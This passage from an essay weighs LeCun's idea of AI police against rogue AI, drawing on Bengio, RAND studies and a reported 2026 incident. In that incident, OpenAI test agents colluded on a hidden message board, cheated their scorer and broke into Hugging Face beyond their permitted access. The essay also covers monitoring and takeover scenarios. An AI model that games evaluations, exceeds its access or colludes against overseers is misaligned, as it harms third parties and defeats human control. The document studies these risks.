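The risk of catastrophe is then approximately

P<sub>A</sub> × [1 − (1 − P<sub>B</sub>)(1 − P<sub>C</sub>)] × (1 − P<sub>D</sub>).

Police AI would raise P<sub>D</sub>. Giving everyone access to superhuman AI might raise it too, but would also raise P<sub>B</sub> and P<sub>C</sub>. As an illustration, if P<sub>A</sub> is 0.8, P<sub>B</sub> and P<sub>C</sub> are 0.5 each, and P<sub>D</sub> is 0.9, the risk is 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.1, or 6 percent. Openness could raise the middle term to at most 1, so it would reduce the risk if it cut the chance that the defenses fail by more than a quarter. If P<sub>B</sub> and P<sub>C</sub> were 0.01 each, the middle term would be about 0.02, and openness could make it many times larger. LeCun's case for openness is therefore strongest if someone is very likely to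 build a rogue AI anyway, which is closer to Bengio's view than to his own.

In his 2024 essay, Bengio addressed the argument that if everyone had an AGI, the good AIs would win because there are more good people. He replied that an owner's good intentions don't guarantee that the AI will behave well. He also doubted that the majority would win. The outcome depends on the offense–defense balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount spent on defense, and a rogue AI could choose the kind of attack that favored it most. His main example was a bioweapon, which an attacker could develop in secret and release all at once while the defenders were still looking for a cure. Human armies rarely use such weapons because they might infect their own side, but a rogue AI trying to eliminate humanity wouldn't face that risk.

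The RAND report LeCun cited doesn't rebut Bengio's argument, because it covered the systems of the time and Bengio was writing about future ones. The kind of surveillance Drexler described might address the threat, since making a pathogen takes physical equipment that someone could detect. More good AIs wouldn't help much unless they were monitoring the laboratory where the pathogen was being made.

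Bengio added that once developers release an open-source system, they can't repair the copies other people already have. Publishing a police AI would create a similar problem, because a rogue AI could download it and practice against it until it found a way to win.

Bengio (2025), in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, proposed a different kind of guard, a "Scientist AI" that would try to understand the world without pursuing goals in it. It would monitor AI agents and serve as their guardrail. With no goals, it should have no reason to seek power itself. But it could restrain only the agents whose operators had installed it. As Bengio had noted in the FAQ, people could also turn an AI without goals into an agent by writing a fairly simple program around it. Someone might still have to stop the agents that escaped this supervision.

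### LeCun's statements of 2025 and 2026

LeCun has since left Meta. LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, give his new post as executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs.

Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes part of a talk LeCun gave in Paris around 2025. In it, he called for systems that are "controllable and safe by design", unlike LLMs, which developers try to make safe by fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). In a 2026 paper, he, Goldfeder and colleagues argue for specialized AI but don't suggest using it against rogue systems. He neither repeats nor withdraws the police argument in the transcribed passage or the paper. If his designs worked, they would supply the trustworthy AI he assumed in his 2024 argument. That AI would then be needed only to stop systems whose builders had left out the safeguards.

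## Would a police AI act in time?

In his 2016 and 2019 arguments, LeCun assumes that the police AI has about as much compute as its target. That might be true when a rogue AI escapes, but the rogue AI could gather far more compute before anyone responds.

### What a head start is worth

In the toy model above, a rogue AI that spends 40 percent of its compute on defense survives once k × e exceeds 2.5. Suppose that e is 1 and that the rogue AI starts with as much compute as the police AI. Suppose also that it doubles its compute every month, by renting servers or taking over other people's, while the police AI's compute stays fixed. After t months, k equals 2<sup>t</sup>, which passes 2.5 after about 1.3 months (log<sub>2</sub> 2.5). If the rogue AI doubled its compute every week, it would need about nine days.

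Giving the police AI more compute gives it little extra time to respond. A rogue AI that started with a tenth of the police AI's compute would have to increase its own compute 25-fold, which would take 4.6 months at a rate of doubling every month. If it started with a hundredth, it would need eight months. A police AI that took a year to respond would need more than 1,600 times the rogue AI's starting compute.

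A rogue AI might not keep doubling steadily, because it could run out of servers to rent, and the owners of stolen ones might notice. The police AI could grow too, and if both grew at the same rate, k wouldn't change. But the police AI might grow more slowly, because its owners might hesitate to take over other people's data centers, while a rogue AI would have no reason to respect property or public opinion.

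LeCun replied in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview that progress would be gradual and that other groups would quickly copy any breakthrough, citing DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo as an example. Copying was indeed quick by research standards. DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, a later version, in October 2017, and Facebook released its own open version of the method in May 2018. In the toy model, though, the rogue AI's compute doubles every month, so it grows 64-fold in six months.

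The reply works best against the fear that one laboratory will suddenly get far ahead of everyone else. It also gives some reason to expect that people would get to practice on weak rogue AIs before facing a strong one. But it doesn't address the resources a rogue AI could gather after escaping. If defenders copied its design, they would have an equally capable AI but no additional chips to run it on.

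### Why cheap attacks could help either side

A police AI could make up for a late start if attacking were much easier than defending. People who think it is usually argue that a defender has to secure every weak point, while an attacker needs to find only one. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this the "many-to-one" problem.

In LeCun's proposal, the police AI attacks the rogue AI, so it should benefit if offense has the advantage over defense. If each unit of defense cancelled only half a unit of attack, the rogue AI in the toy model would need five times the police AI's compute to survive, and it would take 2.3 months to get there instead of 1.3.

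But the rogue AI can attack too. Suppose each side has 100 units of compute, and each unit used to attack destroys two of the opponent's. Whichever side strikes first can then wipe out the other with half its own compute. The rogue AI can choose when to attack, while the police AI has to wait until somebody identifies the target. The rogue AI could also ignore the police AI and attack people, a possibility that LeCun's comparison of two machines leaves out.

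If defense were easier, people would be safer from attack, but the police would also find it harder to force a rogue AI out of the computers it held. The many-to-one problem puts the police at a disadvantage in both roles, because they have to block every way in when the rogue AI attacks and find every copy when it hides.

In *Michael Thiessen's Shortform*, a set of short posts on LessWrong, Thiessen argues that an AI guarding his home couldn't simply wait for attacks, because another AI might cut off the power or destroy the guard's processor with a laser. He draws the stronger conclusion that the guard would have to monitor and control a hugely outsized part of the world, possibly all of it, to do its job.

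That may go too far. Human police protect homes without running the power station, because other people guard it. Police AIs could divide the work the same way, but every home would then depend on the worst-guarded part of the system. The more seriously one takes Thiessen's point, the more LeCun's proposal resembles the standing police order described earlier, with wide powers and constant surveillance.

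### Digital vermin and hunter/killer AI

The closest study of an AI built to destroy a rogue AI is Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), published by the RAND Corporation. Vermeer considers a case in which AI police would already be late, because the rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and a catastrophe is imminent. He asks what the United States could do alone and at short notice. He leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data center, so his conclusions don't apply to a rogue AI that people catch while it is still in one building.

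Vermeer considers two kinds of AI tool. Both are narrow models designed to have limited or no freedom to act on their own, so they closely resemble LeCun's specialized machine. "Digital vermin", an idea he credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needed. "Hunter/killer AI" would track the rogue AI to each computer it had infected and remove it.

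| | Digital vermin | Hunter/killer AI |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Starve the rogue AI of compute | Find and delete every copy |
| Needs | Hacking ability, the ability to modify itself, and ideally a kill switch | Hacking ability, enough strength to beat an adaptable opponent, and human control or alignment |
| Main doubt | The rogue AI might adapt faster and wipe the vermin out | Strength and control might be incompatible |

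Vermeer thinks the safest assumption is that the vermin could hack, since the rogue AI would presumably already have that ability and people could therefore build it. He is less sure of the other assumptions, such as that the vermin could evolve quickly enough to evade a powerful opponent. He treats a kill switch as optional because the rogue AI might discover it and use it against the vermin. Without one, people might defeat the rogue AI and be left with the vermin. While working, the vermin would also take compute from anyone else using the same machines.

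A deeper problem is that, to compete with an unrestrained opponent, the hunter/killer might need the same independence that made the opponent dangerous. Bengio warned that the defender might turn out to be misaligned. Vermeer adds that precautions against this, such as pairing the hunter/killer with a second AI that keeps it within limits, could make it too weak to win.

He also thinks the hunter/killer would have an advantage in compute. The rogue AI would have to scrounge for it among scattered devices and fight their defenses, while the hunter/killer could have whole data centers. He thinks this might outweigh the handicap of human control, if capability depends on compute. This supports LeCun better than the claim that specialists always win, but it requires the police to have far more compute than their target, which becomes less safe to assume the longer the rogue AI's head start is.

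Vermeer concludes that AI tools look "relatively more likely to be effective" than his other options but are "highly speculative" and could themselves escape control. One alternative was to set off nuclear weapons in space so that their electromagnetic pulses damaged the electronics below. He roughly estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 detonations, which other nuclear powers might mistake for an attack. The other was to shut down the internet, which would hinder the rogue AI without removing it. He suggests using hunter/killers first and shutting down the internet afterward, which makes sense because a hunter/killer would presumably need the internet to reach its target.

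He calls the analysis preliminary, and nobody has built either tool. His strongest recommendation is to prevent such a crisis, and his next is to plan with other countries before one begins.

### Knowing whom to fight

A police AI must also be able to identify its target. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times to test how officials might handle this problem. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents and had to recommend a response to the president.

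They wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, so identifying the attacker quickly became one of their main concerns. Many also thought that a rogue AI, if responsible, had spread so far that an effective response might be nearly impossible. The scenario assumed this spread, so their pessimism isn't evidence of how far a real rogue AI would get. Their disagreement over the attacker is more informative. LeCun gave his police "jurisdiction" over AI systems and never over humans, but a police AI would be attacking a state if the supposed rogue AI it was sent after actually belonged to the Chinese government.

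### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given them a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym and turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure what they could do. Nobody had told them to attack anyone outside the test.

The fullest account of their behavior is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 communicated on an unauthorized message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI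 never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents were trying to pass the test. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of ExploitGym's target programs can't be beaten in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They soon figured out how to produce the right answers, but they expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. This is a small-scale example of instrumental convergence, since an ordinary goal led the agents to seek access they hadn't been given.

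OpenAI published its own technical report, which shows how many chances to intervene had already passed:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A security alert leads OpenAI's responders to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advise that it need not stop. |
| July 5 | After a second alert, OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline. |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume. |
| July 8 | Agents regain access to the internet and start a new message board. |
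| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was responsible. |
| July 19 | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents. |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects them to Hugging Face and begins shutting down the test. |

OpenAI therefore took nine days from the start of the intrusion to learn that its own agents were responsible. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that on July 17 OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. In the toy model, a rogue AI that doubled its compute monthly would grow by about a quarter in nine days. One that doubled it weekly would grow 2.4-fold and almost reach the threshold.

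OpenAI's alarms went off two weeks before the intrusion, but people misjudged what they meant, so faster alarms would not have been enough. A police AI with the authority to stop suspicious activity might have ended the incident on June 27. It might also have stopped many harmless experiments, because tests of hacking ability are supposed to look like hacking. Whoever set its threshold would still have to judge which warning signs were serious enough to act on, as OpenAI's staff failed to do correctly.

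No AI hunted the agents down. Many of their runs, including those of all the main coordinators that METR identified, ended early on July 12 for reasons METR couldn't determine. The attack then slowed, and Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on July 13. A week later, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 repositories that had served as message boards. By then, agents running on a different model had found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of an internal OpenAI system. A police AI would have to stop the rogue AI and also remove what it left behind.

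### What AI did for the defenders

AI did help the defenders in other ways. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a system that uses language models to sort security alerts first revealed the intrusion. The company then used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days.

However, the alerts did not lead anyone to stop the attack at the start. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the Italian IT firm noze's summary of a later Hugging Face report, several security systems detected signs of the attack, but nobody raised the priority of these signals or connected them while the attack was at its height. The attack took place largely over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day.

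Hugging Face's choice of AI supports LeCun's case for openness. The company first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers. Relying on closed models would have left the defenders worse equipped than the attackers, who weren't bound by any usage policy. The blocked work was also a mild case of Vermeer's dilemma, in which the restrictions that make an AI safe to release make it less useful as police.

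OpenAI's products include an automatic review system that checks what agents do, but the company hadn't used it in the test. When OpenAI later ran it on some of the agents' records, it flagged many of the dangerous actions. This is probably the best evidence from the incident that AI can police AI, although the system watches agents from the start and doesn't have to chase them after they escape. The agents also hadn't tried to get past it, and they might have behaved differently if they had expected it.

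### Would the police side with the rogue AI?

LeCun assumes that the police AI and the rogue AI will be opponents. In July, agents that were supposed to work alone readily cooperated with others they had just discovered. METR looked at 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, and more than 90 percent quickly joined in. Their written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as out of bounds. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, often after "recruiter" agents pressed them to.

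METR's staff had six days for their investigation and more than a thousand very long transcripts to review, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was examining. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. A second AI reviewer then suggested that the first might have made the behavior sound too worrying, partly because the other agents had approved the behavior. METR found no instance of the model lying but wasn't confident it could detect one. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, argued that this method would "fail catastrophically" against AIs that really were scheming together.

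This doesn't prove that a police AI would change sides. The agents were all trying to beat the same scorer on the same test, so they had a reason to cooperate that a police AI with the opposite task would lack. At least one agent saw what the others were doing, judged it malicious and didn't take part. A police AI could also use a model from a different developer, as Hugging Face did when it chose GLM-5.2. That would make it less likely to side with the rogue AI, though models trained on similar data by similar methods may still share some tendencies.

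The incident is weaker evidence about a far more capable rogue AI. These agents ran on OpenAI's computers, so the company could shut them down once it understood what was happening. They also made little effort to hide from people. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, writes in a summary titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, and that most of their concealment was aimed at the scorer. OpenAI still needed nine days to trace the attack, even though the agents left tens of thousands of messages on its own servers, so a rogue AI that was trying to stay hidden would probably have a longer head start. However, OpenAI has tightened its monitoring since July and may trace a similar attack faster.

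### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

Police AI could rely less on a quick response by closing security holes in advance, as Drexler wanted for his well-prepared world. The July incident suggests that keeping up would be hard. After the July 5 alert, OpenAI blocked the flaw that its agents had used to take control of an internal service called Artifactory, and the next day it reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. From July 8, agents got back onto the internet through a separate, previously unknown flaw in the same software.

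OpenAI has since used its own models to search its key systems for flaws, and it recommends that other organizations have AI agents continually test their defenses by attacking them. But a rogue AI with similar abilities could find the same flaws and exploit them immediately, while defenders waited for people to write, check and install repairs. A police AI could also exploit unrepaired flaws to break into computers the rogue AI had taken over, so slow repairs would help both AIs attack and leave everyone else exposed.

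Hugging Face used AI to detect and study the break-in, but its security team cut off the agents' access, so this was not the contest between AIs that LeCun imagined. To test his claim, researchers would have to set a defending AI against an attacking AI with the same compute and vary how long the attacker operated in the network before the defender started.
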